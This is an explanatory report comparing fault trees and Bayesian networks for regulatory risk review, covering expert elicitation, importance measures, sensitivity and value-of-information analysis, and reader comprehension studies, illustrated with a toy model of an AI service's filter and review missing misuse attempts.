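Blomaard and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how much accuracy a formula loses. They took tables that experts had filled in completely and tried to rebuild them from fewer numbers. For the largest table, from a network about polar bear survival, ranked nodes matched the experts' most likely state in only 57% of rows. The best short method, which interpolates between the best and worst rows and weights the parents, needed 11 numbers and matched in 76%. These figures are optimistic because a computer chose the inputs that best fitted the full table, which a modeller wouldn't have in practice.

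### Questions that leave a record

Experts often have to supply the inputs, whichever formula a modeller uses. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (Barons, Hanea and colleagues, 2025) describes what sound procedures for collecting these inputs have in common. The questions have a clear operational meaning, at least four to six experts with different backgrounds answer them, and the rules are open enough for someone else to repeat the process. The procedure should also reduce bias and allow some form of validation.

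Roger Cooke's method goes furthest towards letting an outsider check the experts themselves. Each expert works alone and gives three values for each quantity: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst mixes the real questions with calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. If an expert's ranges are right, the truth should fall outside them about one time in ten. The calibration score is low when the expert's record would be very unlikely if the ranges were right, and a second score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst uses both scores to weight the experts' answers. A reviewer who has the answers can recompute the weights, or leave out one expert and see what changes.

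The method assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. It can also fail to produce usable weights. In their 2003 study, Roelen and colleagues asked four experts 53 questions, 18 of them for calibration. The experts' performance varied so much that the weighted combination did badly, and the team gave all four equal weight instead. The network then used only the middle values, so it left out the experts' uncertainty.

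In SHELF, the Sheffield framework, experts discuss a question to reach a judgement that the whole group can accept. In the IDEA protocol, experts give estimates, discuss them and estimate again, but a formula combines the final figures. Discussion can reveal that two experts understood a question differently. But an agreed figure doesn't show who disagreed or by how much, so reviewers can judge a consensus properly only if the facilitator also kept the first, separate answers. They need the same record when a language model supplies the estimates, as in some recent methods that Perkusich and colleagues mention.

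### The human performance models in CATS

CATS used Cooke's method for its three models of human error. Krugla built the one for maintenance technicians and summarises the other two:

| Model | Experts | Calibration questions | Best calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | 5 | 8 | 0.66 |
| Air traffic control | 6, one with unusable answers | 12 | 0.10 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 13 | 0.00009 |

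Scores from different numbers of questions are only roughly comparable, but the maintenance expert clearly did badly. Krugla reports this and explains that the project was short of time and suitable experts were hard to find. Two of the air traffic control experts did even worse, but the method could give more weight to their better-calibrated colleagues, which was impossible for maintenance because it had only one expert.

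The consortium needed one rank correlation for each influence on human error. Few people can estimate a correlation directly, so the analysts asked how likely one variable is to be above its median if the other is above its own, then converted that probability to a rank correlation. A probability of 0.5 means no connection, which is a rank correlation of 0, and a probability of 0.7 converts to 0.57.

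The conversion from the expert's probability to a rank correlation is only right if the analyst and the expert interpret the question the same way. To measure the effect of fatigue, Krugla asks what portion of 10,000 technicians, selected from 20,000 because their fatigue is above the median "or above a certain percentile", will make more than the median number of errors. The expert said 0.7, which gives a rank correlation of 0.57 if the 10,000 are the more tired half. Krugla's calculation instead applies the answer to technicians above class 4 on a seven-point sleepiness scale, and gets 0.23. Under the model's assumptions, 0.23 fits only if roughly one technician in 20 is that tired. A reviewer could compare that proportion with the expert's own estimate of how tired technicians are.

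The expert rated the other five influences relative to fatigue, with experience counting as much, workload half as much and the rest less. All six correlations therefore depend on how the expert interpreted the fatigue question. Nothing in the finished network distinguishes 0.23 from any other number, so a reviewer can spot the problem only because Krugla printed the question, the answer and the conversion.

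Variable names can also mislead reviewers. In the maintenance model, "workload" means the estimated delay, in hours, before the aircraft is released. Krugla says this delay mostly depends on whether spare parts and a mechanic are available. A reviewer who saw only the diagram would probably think the arrow from workload to errors showed how being busy affects the number of errors people make.

A rank correlation also assumes that an influence always runs in the same direction. The air traffic control experts thought that controllers make fewer errors when they handle more aircraft, because a busy controller stays alert, and the rank correlation is −0.18. In one of Krugla's test runs, setting the number of aircraft to 15 lowers the expected number of errors by about a sixth. The experts' reason is on record, so a reviewer can challenge it. But an expert who believes that controllers make mistakes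 both when they are bored and when they are swamped cannot express this with one correlation.

Krugla's questionnaire also told the maintenance expert that the model's structure was "not subject of discussion" and that the influence of each variable doesn't depend on the others. The second assumption rules out combinations like those that made the noisy-OR table inaccurate, such as an inexperienced technician who copes until the shift handover is rushed. The consortium also joined the variables with a normal distribution, in which the connection between two variables fades at the extremes, and accidents often involve extremes.

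Krugla called the maintenance numbers provisional and expected the project to consult more experts. To find out which numbers went into the finished model, a reviewer would have to read the Delft Institute of Applied Mathematics' *EEMCS final report for the causal modeling for air transport safety (CATS)* (2008), which describes the three models and the software.

### What the record should contain

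The record for an event in a tree can be very short. For the CATS diagram about cracks in an aircraft's pressure cabin, analysts found 3,050 reports of cracks in 153.5 million flights, or about two in 100,000 flights. A reviewer can check the division and then ask what the reports cover. They describe cracks that maintenance staff found, whereas the diagram is about cracks that they should have found, so the figure may not measure quite the right thing. That took two sentences to discover. A network's table needs a longer record:

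| Item | Fault tree basic event | Conditional probability table |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The fault and when it counts | The variable, each parent, and the meaning of every state |
| Numbers | One probability, with its range | Every row, or the formula and its inputs |
| Source | Failures counted and time in operation, or expert judgement | The same for each row, marked as data, judgement or formula |
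| Expert judgement | Question, experts and separate answers | The same for every input, with conversions, calibration results and weights |
| Dependence | Independent, or covered by a common-cause factor | How the parents combine, and which generated rows an expert checked |
| History | Author, date and later changes | The same, including changes to the parents |

Published networks seldom come with all of this. Barons and colleagues drew up a reporting checklist and applied it to 15 papers, five of which they had also used to design it. About 70% of the papers listed and defined their variables, but few offered the network online. Fewer than half obtained probabilities from experts, and only half of those, about three papers, described the procedure. A regulator could demand more from an applicant than these research papers provide, but a reviewer can't assume that the record exists.

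### Which tables hide their assumptions

Reviewers can check tables that act as gates and small tables that give a source for each row, such as Bearfield and Marsh's table for the derailed train. The critics are right that reviewers can't check a large table that a developer publishes as bare numbers. A reviewer can sometimes work out that noisy-OR produced such a table, because six of the 32 rows then determine all the others, but this doesn't show whether an expert ever looked at the row in which both sources of evidence are missing. Rank correlations are fewer, but reviewers can't check them either if the wording of the questions used to elicit them is lost.

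When the developer supplies the formula used to fill in a probability table, along with its inputs, a reviewer can see and dispute the assumption about how the causes combine without reading hundreds of rows. Fault trees still have an advantage, because their beta factor, though also a shortcut, means the same thing in every tree, so reviewers know what to ask about it. In a network, the formula may change from one table to the next, and the reviewer has to ask each time whether the causes combine that way.

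## What sensitivity and value-of-information reports show a reviewer

A reviewer who can't check every number in a model needs to know which ones could change the result. Sensitivity analysis finds them by changing an input or an assumption and recalculating. Fault tree analysts have a few standard measures for this, which US reactor operators have used in regulatory work for at least 25 years. Bayesian network modelers have more methods to choose from and fewer conventions about what to report.

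### Importance measures for fault trees

As the probability of one basic event goes from 0 to 1, the probability of the top event changes in a straight line. The standard importance measures all come from that line. If R is the current probability of the top event, R₁ is its value when the basic event is certain, and R₀ is its value when the basic event is impossible, then:

Birnbaum importance = R₁ − R₀

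Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

Birnbaum importance is the slope of the line relating risk to an event's probability. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if the part were certain to fail, so a high value marks a part that has to stay reliable. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves the event, so a high value marks a part worth improving. Analysts usually estimate it by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets that contain the event and dividing by the total risk. Some report risk reduction worth (R / R₀) instead, which Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) write as 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely) in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*.

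The misuse tree with a beta of 0.12 has a total of about 0.02 and these importance measures:

| Basic event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause defeats both checks | 0.012 | 0.61 | 0.99 | about 50 |
| Filter misses for its own reasons | 0.088 | 0.39 | 0.087 | about 5 |
| Review misses for its own reasons | 0.088 | 0.39 | 0.087 | about 5 |

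A reviewer can see from the first row that the beta deserves the most attention. In the plain tree, which omits the common cause, the filter has a risk achievement worth of 10. The risk without a filter is 0.10 in both trees, but the plain tree has a baseline risk of 0.01 instead of 0.02. Omitting the common cause therefore makes the filter look twice as important as it is.

Importance measures apply to one event at a time. In the table, the filter and the review each have a risk achievement worth of about 5, but if both were certain to miss, the risk would be about 50 times higher. Analysts can't add up the values for a group and instead have to set the probabilities of all its events to 1 and recalculate, according to the NRC's guide to uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin,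 Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

A conservative estimate in one part of a model can also make another part look less important. If the analyst doubled the figure for the shared cause to 0.024 as a precaution, the filter's own failures would account for 24% of the risk instead of 39%, although the filter had not changed.

In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the ACRS told the NRC's chairman that the thresholds for calling equipment important were somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, equipment counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, or if either measure was very high. Other applications used different thresholds, and nobody knew how the choice of threshold affected core damage frequency. The committee wanted the expert panels that classify equipment to also receive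 sensitivity analyses and results from alternative methods. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* notes that the literature doesn't always define the measures consistently, so a report should print its formulas.

### Sweeps and tornado charts for networks

The counterpart for a network is the one-way sensitivity function, which gives the result as one number in a table varies and the others stay fixed. In the misuse network, if s is the share of skilled attackers, the probability that both checks miss is:

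0.09 × s + 0.0025 × (1 − s) = 0.0875 × s + 0.0025

The result rises from 0.011 when s is 0.1 to 0.038 when s is 0.4. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.03, the risk is acceptable as long as the share of skilled attackers is no more than 0.31. Drouin and colleagues call such a crossing point "transitional" and ask whether realistic evidence could support a value that high. A reviewer can ask the developer the same question without knowing much about Bayesian networks.

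If a variable has more than two states, raising the probability of one state means lowering the probabilities of the others. Modellers usually lower them in proportion, and should state in the report if they did something else.

A tornado chart shows the sweeps for several inputs as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top. These are the figures for a chart that halves and doubles each of the network's five inputs, with an extra row in which two inputs move together:

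| Input | Current value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of skilled attackers | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Filter's miss rate, skilled attackers | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Review's miss rate, skilled attackers | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Filter's miss rate, others | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Review's miss rate, others | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Both miss rates for skilled attackers | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.074 |

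A reviewer with time to check only three numbers would start with the first three rows. But the last row matters more if the same team of testers estimated both miss rates, because a team less skilled than real attackers would have underestimated both. A chart that varies one input at a time would not show the effect of both errors together.

Drouin and colleagues show how much shared data can matter, using the example of two parallel valves whose failure probabilities come from the same records and average 0.0015. Multiplying the averages gives a 2.3 in a million probability that both valves fail. The correct average is 6.0 in a million, because if one valve is worse than the records suggest, the other is too.

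The width of each bar also depends on the range the modeller chose. If the developer had varied the share of skilled attackers only between 0.15 and 0.25, the result would have stayed below 0.025 and the input would have looked harmless. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts commonly change values by factors of 2, 5 or 10, and say that these factors need to be justified by the cause of the uncertainty.

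When modellers generate a table from a formula, the sensitivity report should vary the expert's inputs to the formula rather than individual rows of the table. Varying one row of a 32-row noisy-OR table usually has little effect on the result, because any particular combination of causes is rare, but the probability that an expert gives for a single cause affects 16 rows.

### Variance shares

Another way to rank the inputs is to give each one a probability distribution that describes its uncertainty, then calculate how much of the result's variance it accounts for. Suppose the share of skilled attackers is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, each miss rate for skilled attackers 0.2 or 0.4, and each miss rate for other attackers 0.03 or 0.07. The share of skilled attackers then accounts for 44% of the variance, each miss rate for skilled attackers for 21%, and each miss rate for other attackers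 for less than 1%. The remaining 13% comes from interactions between inputs. This ranking puts the share of skilled attackers above the two miss rates it tied with in the tornado chart, but only because the modeller gave it a wider range in proportion to its value.

Network software can also report a different quantity with a similar name, "sensitivity to findings", which measures how much a person would learn about the outcome by observing another variable. *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of Marine Accidents Using a Human Factor Framework* (Chen, 2010) presents a network of the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and includes an appendix on these reports in Netica, a commercial program.

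In the misuse network, learning whether the filter missed an attempt accounts for 18% of the variance in whether the misuse succeeds, while learning whether the attacker is skilled accounts for only 6%. A report on findings therefore ranks the filter first, but a report on inputs ranks the share of skilled attackers first. Both are correct, but if a developer labelled either one just "sensitivity", the reviewer couldn't tell which it was.

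Sensitivities also change once there is evidence. If an investigator knows that the filter missed an attempt, the probability that the review misses it too is (0.0875 × s + 0.0025) / (0.25 × s + 0.05). This probability rises only from 0.15 to 0.25 as s rises from 0.1 to 0.4, whereas the original result more than triples. A developer who intends to update the network during operation, for example after each incident, should also report the sensitivities for those cases.

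### Changes of structure

Sweeping the numbers leaves the diagram as it was. To see what the diagram contributes, the modeller has to add or delete nodes and arrows and recalculate. All three of these structures fit a filter that misses 10% of attempts:

| Structure | Probability that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| The checks are independent | 0.01 |
| The attacker's skill affects both checks | 0.02 |
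| Reviewers see only accounts that the filter has flagged | 0.10 |

Deleting the common cause halves the result, and a one-way sweep can't reproduce that change. Setting the share of skilled attackers to zero would remove the dependence, but it would also cut each check's overall miss rate from 10% to 5%, which contradicts the test results. Adding the missing arrow from the filter to the review raises the result fivefold, much more than any one-way sweep did.

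Drouin and colleagues expect changes of this kind for nuclear fault trees and event trees. If a doubtful assumption affects the logic of the model, the analyst should pick credible alternatives, change the trees and recalculate the risk for each. An alternative might add new cut sets, accident sequences or whole classes of accident. Because this takes a lot of work, they let the analyst skip it if the affected sequences are so rare that the limit would still hold in the worst case.

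They also exempt what they call consensus models, which have a published basis and peer review and which the relevant community has widely adopted. Their examples include two standard methods for calculating common-cause failures in fault trees. An analyst who uses one of these methods doesn't have to try a rival, but must still account for uncertainty in its parameters. A developer who models attacker skill in a new network would have to defend the structure against alternatives. The fault tree therefore takes less work to submit, but I don't think its assumption about dependence is any more likely to be true for AI misuse, since the consensus developed for equipment such as pumps and valves.

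Nobody seems to have counted how often published network studies test other structures. Perkusich and colleagues kept their diagrams fixed, and Khakzad and colleagues presented the alarm they added to the propane system as an improvement, not as a test of the diagram. Chen uses sensitivity analysis partly to validate the ferry network. Sensitivity analysis can show that a number has an implausible effect, but not that a cause is missing, unless someone adds that cause and recalculates.

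### A failed filter and a disabled filter

To calculate risk achievement worth, the analyst assumes that a part has failed. In a model with common causes, the result depends on why it failed. If someone observes that the filter missed an attempt, the risk rises to 0.20, as in the investigator's case earlier, which is 10 times its original value. Switching the filter off for an upgrade reveals nothing about the attacker, so the review's chance of missing an attempt stays at 0.10 and the risk rises to only 5 times its original value.

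A modeller who sets the filter's node to "misses" in a network program gets the tenfold figure, because the program treats the setting as evidence. To get the fivefold figure, the modeller has to first delete the arrow from the attacker's skill to the filter. The two reports would differ only in the number.

Fault tree analysts have the same problem. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, who work for a company that sells fault tree software, set out three ways to treat a failed part that shares common causes with others. Applied to the misuse tree, they give:

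| Treatment | What the analyst assumes about the filter | Risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common cause | It is out for a reason that can't affect the review | 0.10 | 5 times |
| Conditional | It failed, and the review may share the cause | 0.20 | 10 times |
| Full common cause | Every shared cause that involves it has occurred | 1 | 50 times |

Bäckström and colleagues want the analyst to choose a treatment for each category of event, so that the choice is systematic and a reviewer can audit it. They don't recommend one treatment for every purpose.

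The NRC and reactor operators have argued at length over this choice. When inspectors find that poor practice at a plant made a part fail, the agency raises its estimate of the probability that the backup parts will fail too. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), this adjustment often contributes much of the estimated risk. Operators have therefore spent considerable resources trying to show that a failure was independent, often by testing the backup or comparing small components.

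The NRC rejects both arguments. It gives no credit for a successful test, because if everything that worked counted as certain to work, any event that stopped short of core damage would have zero risk. It also defines the cause broadly. If poor control of procedures led someone to set a switch wrongly on one valve, the same weakness could have led to a different mistake on the second valve, even if its switch was set correctly. The agency admits that the method can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

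Bäckström and colleagues describe a tool for monitoring risk at a running plant that treats tests in the opposite way. If users record that the related parts have passed a test, the tool drops the common-cause adjustment. A Bayesian network needs no separate rule for this, because the effect of a test follows from its probability tables. This helps only if the network includes the shared causes that matter, which is what the NRC and the operators were arguing about.

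### Value of information

Sensitivity results don't show whether learning more would change a decision. Value of information is the expected gain from learning an uncertain quantity before making a decision, so calculating it requires costs as well as probabilities. Chen adds decision and cost nodes to the ferry network, which makes it an influence diagram, to compare safety measures.

Suppose that a successful misuse costs 100 and that the developer can apply a further safeguard to an attempt, which costs 1.5 and halves the risk. The expected cost of an attempt is:

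| What the developer knows | Risk | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the attacker | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.5 + 1.00 = 2.50 | 2.00 |
| The attacker is skilled | 0.09 | 9.00 | 1.5 + 4.50 = 6.00 | 6.00 |
| The attacker is not skilled | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1.5 + 0.125 ≈ 1.63 | 0.25 |

A developer who doesn't know whether an attacker is skilled does best without the safeguard and expects to lose 2.00 per attempt. If the developer knew, they would apply the safeguard only to the fifth of attempts made by skilled attackers, and the expected loss would fall to 0.2 × 6.00 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.40. Knowing whether the attacker is skilled is therefore worth 0.60 per attempt, so the developer should pay no more than that for a perfect check.

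A real check would be imperfect. If it flagged 80% of skilled attackers and 10% of the others, the developer would apply the safeguard to flagged attempts. The expected loss would then be 1.63, and the check would be worth 0.37.

A study could instead estimate the overall share of skilled attackers more precisely. The safeguard is worth applying to every attempt only if the risk is above 0.03, which requires a share above 0.31. If the share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, finding out which would be worth nothing, because the developer would leave the safeguard out either way, even though this uncertainty accounted for 44% of the variance. If the share were 0.4 with a probability of one third and 0.1 otherwise, the average would still be 0.2, but the study would be worth 0.125 per attempt.

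Drouin and colleagues apply a similar idea but leave out costs. They treat an uncertainty as "key" only if it could push the result up to or past the limit for the decision. An uncertainty that moves the result a long way is not key if the result stays well below the limit.

A reviewer needs to check the costs in a value-of-information report as carefully as the probabilities. If the safeguard cost more than 4.5, it wouldn't be worth applying even to skilled attackers, and knowing an attacker's skill would be worth nothing. If misuse cost 1,000 instead of 100, the best choice without knowing the attacker's skill would be to apply the safeguard to every attempt, and knowing it would be worth only 0.2. A regulator who counts the harm to the public may therefore calculate a different value and make a different decision than a developer who counts only its own losses, even if both accept the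 same network.

### What a sufficient report contains

In their guide, Drouin and colleagues write that operators applying to the NRC should describe the scope of the model, the limits for the decision, the effect of uncertain parameters, the relevant doubts about the model and their effect on the result, and any significant assumptions. Operators should provide more justification as the result gets closer to the limit. NRC staff then check that the operator carried out each sensitivity analysis correctly and identified the uncertainties that could change the decision. In August 2026, the NRC's web page for the guide listed the 2017 edition as the latest.

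These expectations would suit a Bayesian network with little change, but a network report needs some extra items:

| Item | How a report can mislead without it |
|---|---|
| A formula for each measure, and whether "failed" means observed or disabled | The filter can appear to matter 5 times or 10 times |
| A range for each input, with the evidence for it | A narrow range makes a doubtful input look harmless |
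| Joint changes to inputs that share a source | The highest result in the misuse example is 0.038 instead of 0.074 |
| Credible alternative structures, each recalculated | The result looks stable because every test kept the same arrows |
| Another method of filling the generated tables | The ranking may stay the same while the probability of a bad outcome changes |
| Sensitivities for the evidence that users will enter | An input that matters little at first may matter more after an incident, or the reverse |
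| The decision, limit and costs behind any value of information | The value may hold only for the party that chose the costs |

Alternative structures are the hardest item to judge because the developer decides which ones are credible. A developer who never considered that the service's own reviewers might see only flagged accounts would leave out that structure in good faith, and nothing else in the report would reveal the omission. To find it, the reviewer of the report would have to ask how an attempt moves from one check to the next in the service, rather than examine the mathematics.

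## Whether reviewers can follow a network's reasoning

A reviewer can accept every number in a Bayesian network and still be surprised by its answer. To challenge the answer, the reviewer has to see how the evidence leads to it, and evidence can affect probabilities against the direction of the network's arrows as well as along it.

### From one missed check to the other

In the misuse network, learning that the filter missed an attempt raised the probability of a skilled attacker from 0.2 to 0.6. It also raised the probability of a review miss from 0.10 to 0.20, although no arrow joins the filter and the review.

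Counting attempts is probably the easiest way to see why. Of every 1,000 attempts, the filter misses 100, and 60 of those come from skilled attackers. The review misses 18 of those 60 and 2 of the other 40, or 20 of the 100 in total.

The two checks are related through the attacker's skill until that skill is known, though a reader could easily take the missing arrow between them to mean that they are unrelated. If the investigator knew that the attacker was skilled, the review's chance of missing would be 0.30 whether or not the filter had missed.

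People tend to get this wrong. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely one effect of a common cause was. They gave a higher probability when the other effect was present, even though they already knew whether the cause was present. A reviewer who made the same mistake would put the review's chance of missing above 0.30, counting the filter's miss twice.

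The beta-factor tree gives the same 0.20 with a shorter calculation. Of every 100 filter misses, 12 come from the shared cause, which also makes the review fail. The review independently misses about 8 of the other 88. A reader needs only the tree's two cut sets to follow this.

### Two causes that compete

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning step. A causal step goes from cause to effect, and an evidential step goes from effect to cause. The investigator's inference used one of each. An intercausal step, the hardest kind to follow, goes from one cause to another through a shared effect.

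Suppose the filter can also miss an attempt because a faulty update has broken it. One attempt in ten arrives while the filter is broken, and a broken filter misses everything. Attackers don't know when this happens, so the fault is independent of their skill. The filter now misses 190 of 1,000 attempts, made up of the 100 that arrive while it is broken and 90 of the other 900. Skilled attackers account for 74 of the 190.

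| What the investigator knows | Attacker is skilled | Filter was broken | Review misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The filter missed the attempt | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| It missed, and it was broken | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| It missed, and it was working | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

The miss makes both a broken filter and a skilled attacker more likely. If the investigator then learns that the filter was broken, the fault fully explains the miss, and the probability of a skilled attacker falls back to 0.20. Researchers call this "explaining away". Ruling out the fault instead raises the probability of a skilled attacker.

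Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, report that people usually explain away, but less than the causal structure requires. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists this as one of three known errors, along with the double counting described above and a general tendency to draw overly cautious conclusions. In the example, an investigator who learned of the fault but left the probability of a skilled attacker at 0.39 would estimate the review's chance of missing at one and a half times its correct value.

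The two patterns are easy to confuse because their diagrams differ only in the direction of the arrowheads, but they work in opposite ways. Two effects of one cause are dependent until the reader learns the cause, whereas two independent causes of one effect become dependent once the reader learns the effect.

Fault tree reviewers also have to deal with explaining away. For example, a reactor operator may try to show that a part failed for a reason of its own in order to make a shared cause less likely. The difficulty comes from reasoning about competing causes, so using a fault tree doesn't remove it.

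### What explanations leave out

Researchers have devised several ways of explaining a network's answer to a reader. For the filter's miss in the original misuse network, without the faulty update, the main ones would give roughly this:

| Method | Explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each finding | The miss multiplies the odds of a skilled attacker by six | The route to the review, and how findings combine |
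| Most probable explanation | A skilled attacker whom the review catches (0.42) | An almost equally likely alternative, and the risk itself |
| Chain of influence | The miss makes a skilled attacker more likely, which makes a review miss more likely | The size of each step |
| Scenarios | A skilled attacker beats both checks (0.18), or an ordinary one slips past both (0.02) | Any story that nobody wrote |
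| Generated text | A skilled attacker becomes "strongly" more likely and a review miss "moderately" more likely | The exact probabilities |

The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of states for all the variables the user hasn't observed. Here it is a poor guide for a safety reviewer because its probability is 0.42, while an ordinary attacker whom the review catches is almost as likely, at 0.38. It also leaves out the one-in-five chance that the review misses the attacker.

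Listing the strength of each finding works well when the findings contribute separately, but not when they only matter together. In the misuse network, learning that one check missed raises the probability of a successful misuse from 0.02 to 0.20, which multiplies the odds by 12.25. Applying that factor twice gives a probability of 0.75, but the actual probability when both checks miss is 1.

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, describe a program that traces the paths from the findings to the variable of interest and estimates the effect of each path. If the separate effects don't multiply to give the joint effect, the program presents the paths as one argument. It then turns the strongest arguments into text, choosing words such as "strongly" or "weakly" according to how much each argument changes the odds.

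However, the text describes an approximation. Sevilla and colleagues compared it with a standard calculation on seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes, and the average error in the probability was between 0.07 and 0.14. In the misuse example, their formula gives the review a 0.16 chance of missing instead of 0.20, because it measures each step as though skilled and ordinary attackers were equally common. They argue that the program still picks out the right parts of the reasoning, since its probabilities closely track the standard ones. That may be enough for a medical diagnosis, but an error of 0.07 is more than three times the whole risk in the misuse example.

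They recommend the method for networks of around 20 nodes, because the calculation slows sharply in larger ones. The network in CATS, the Dutch air safety model, is about 70 times that size.

### How readers rated the explanations

Fenton and colleagues wrote in 1997 that networks have "an easily assimilated visual form", but they did not test this on readers. Since then, a few researchers have shown people explanations of a network's reasoning, and have mostly asked them how well they thought they understood.

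Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, gave 20 people from different professions a network about a homicide case and four explanations of it. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks. The plain network and the explanation using scenarios got the most votes for being easy to understand. Twelve people reached a conclusion without doubts using the scenarios, while 13 could not reach any conclusion using a method that presents the evidence in three levels of detail. Participants often asked what the arrows meant.

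The homicide network came from the researchers who had developed the scenario method, and Butz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured that method. They also stress that they measured perceived understanding, so a participant could have felt confident while misunderstanding the network.

Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 of their professional contacts, mostly computer scientists and engineers, and discarded four people's answers. Participants compared the new text with an earlier explanation method and with a bare statement of how the probability had changed. On a five-point scale, they rated the new text 4.1 for helping them understand the result, against about 3.2 for each of the others. It also received 27 of the 41 votes for the most helpful method. But those votes came from only 21 people, who each saw two scenarios, and the Bayesian network had eight nodes. Some participants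 found the new text too detailed.

In a larger 2025 study, *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people online, most of whom knew little about networks. In a quiz after a short introduction, about 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows, but only 65% could pick out an example of a node. The introduction left out intercausal reasoning because it might be too difficult for the public, although the test cases involved it.

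Each participant then saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it. There are three reasons to read these ratings cautiously:

- Babakov and colleagues removed 36 participants, 25 of them for low quiz scores, so the ratings leave out the people who had understood least.
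- The statements that participants rated before and after the explanation were different, and no separate group went without one.
- Nobody saw a faulty network, so the study can't show whether a fluent explanation would also have increased trust in a wrong answer.

The written comments may be more useful to an auditor than the ratings. Some participants asked where the starting probabilities came from, and others asked why the program had grouped certain findings together. When the findings pointed in opposite directions, many wanted to know how much each had counted. Any reviewer could sensibly ask these questions, but a text generated from the network can't show where the starting probabilities came from.

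### Solving problems with a network

There is better evidence that networks help people who build their own. BARD is a program that lets beginners build and query a network, and it includes training. The US intelligence community's research agency funded it to improve analysts' reasoning.

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of the program for individuals on 59 people, using three reasoning problems over two days. On the questions the problems explicitly asked, the 29 people who used the program earned 48% of the marks, and the 30 who had only general training in probability earned 20%. The program's users also had more training, up to three and a half hours compared with one and a half.

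Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the full version, in which members of a team discuss their networks anonymously and a facilitator submits a joint report. They compared 25 teams with 58 individuals who used ordinary office software and had learned pen-and-paper methods. Two of their problems test the patterns described above. In one, a cause explains away another. In the other, two pieces of evidence share a source of error, like the filter and the review. These are the average marks, as a percentage of the maximum:

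| Problem | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining away, part 1 | 23 | 47 |
| Explaining away, part 2 | 18 | 62 |
| Dependent evidence, part 1 | 10 | 23 |
| Dependent evidence, part 2 | 19 | 34 |

The teams did far better on both problems. Some of the gain must come from working in a group, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the networks. About half of the participants in each condition also dropped out. The teams still earned only a quarter to a third of the marks on the problem with dependent evidence, the kind that matters most when comparing networks with fault trees.

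The BARD problems also supplied the probabilities that participants needed. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter what they really believe. But a regulator's reviewer has to decide whether to believe the numbers and arrows in a network that someone else built, and none of the BARD problems tested that.

### Tables and diagrams of risk

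Drawing a risk model as a diagram doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and Paci ran two experiments, with 69 and 83 participants, to compare tables and diagrams that described the same security risks. Participants extracted correct information more successfully from the tables in simple tasks and in some complex ones, although theory had suggested that diagrams would better show how threats, weaknesses and controls are related.

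Those participants were students, but professionals gave a similar result. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* describes an online experiment with 61 professionals who averaged nine years' experience. According to a later summary, also called *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, they too found more correct answers and made fewer mistakes with the tables. Text labels made the diagrams easier to use but didn't close the gap.

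These experiments measured correct answers instead of opinions, so they are stronger evidence than the studies of network explanations. They are less directly relevant, though, because the diagrams were neither fault trees nor Bayesian networks. The tables were also written descriptions of risks, so the result doesn't suggest that readers would cope well with a conditional probability table of 1,000 rows.

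They do offer some support for giving reviewers a list of minimal cut sets, since each row describes in words one way to reach the accident. A network's developer could similarly list the most likely combinations of states that lead to the accident. In the misuse example, the list would have two rows, one for a skilled attacker who gets past both checks (0.018) and one for an ordinary attacker who does (0.002).

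### Bayesian evidence in court

Jurors are a severe test of whether people can follow Bayesian reasoning, because they have no training in it and must reach a decision. In the English rape case *R v Adams*, the prosecution relied almost entirely on a DNA match. The victim had not identified Adams, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A statistician called by the defence showed the jurors how to use Bayes' theorem to combine the match with the rest of the evidence.

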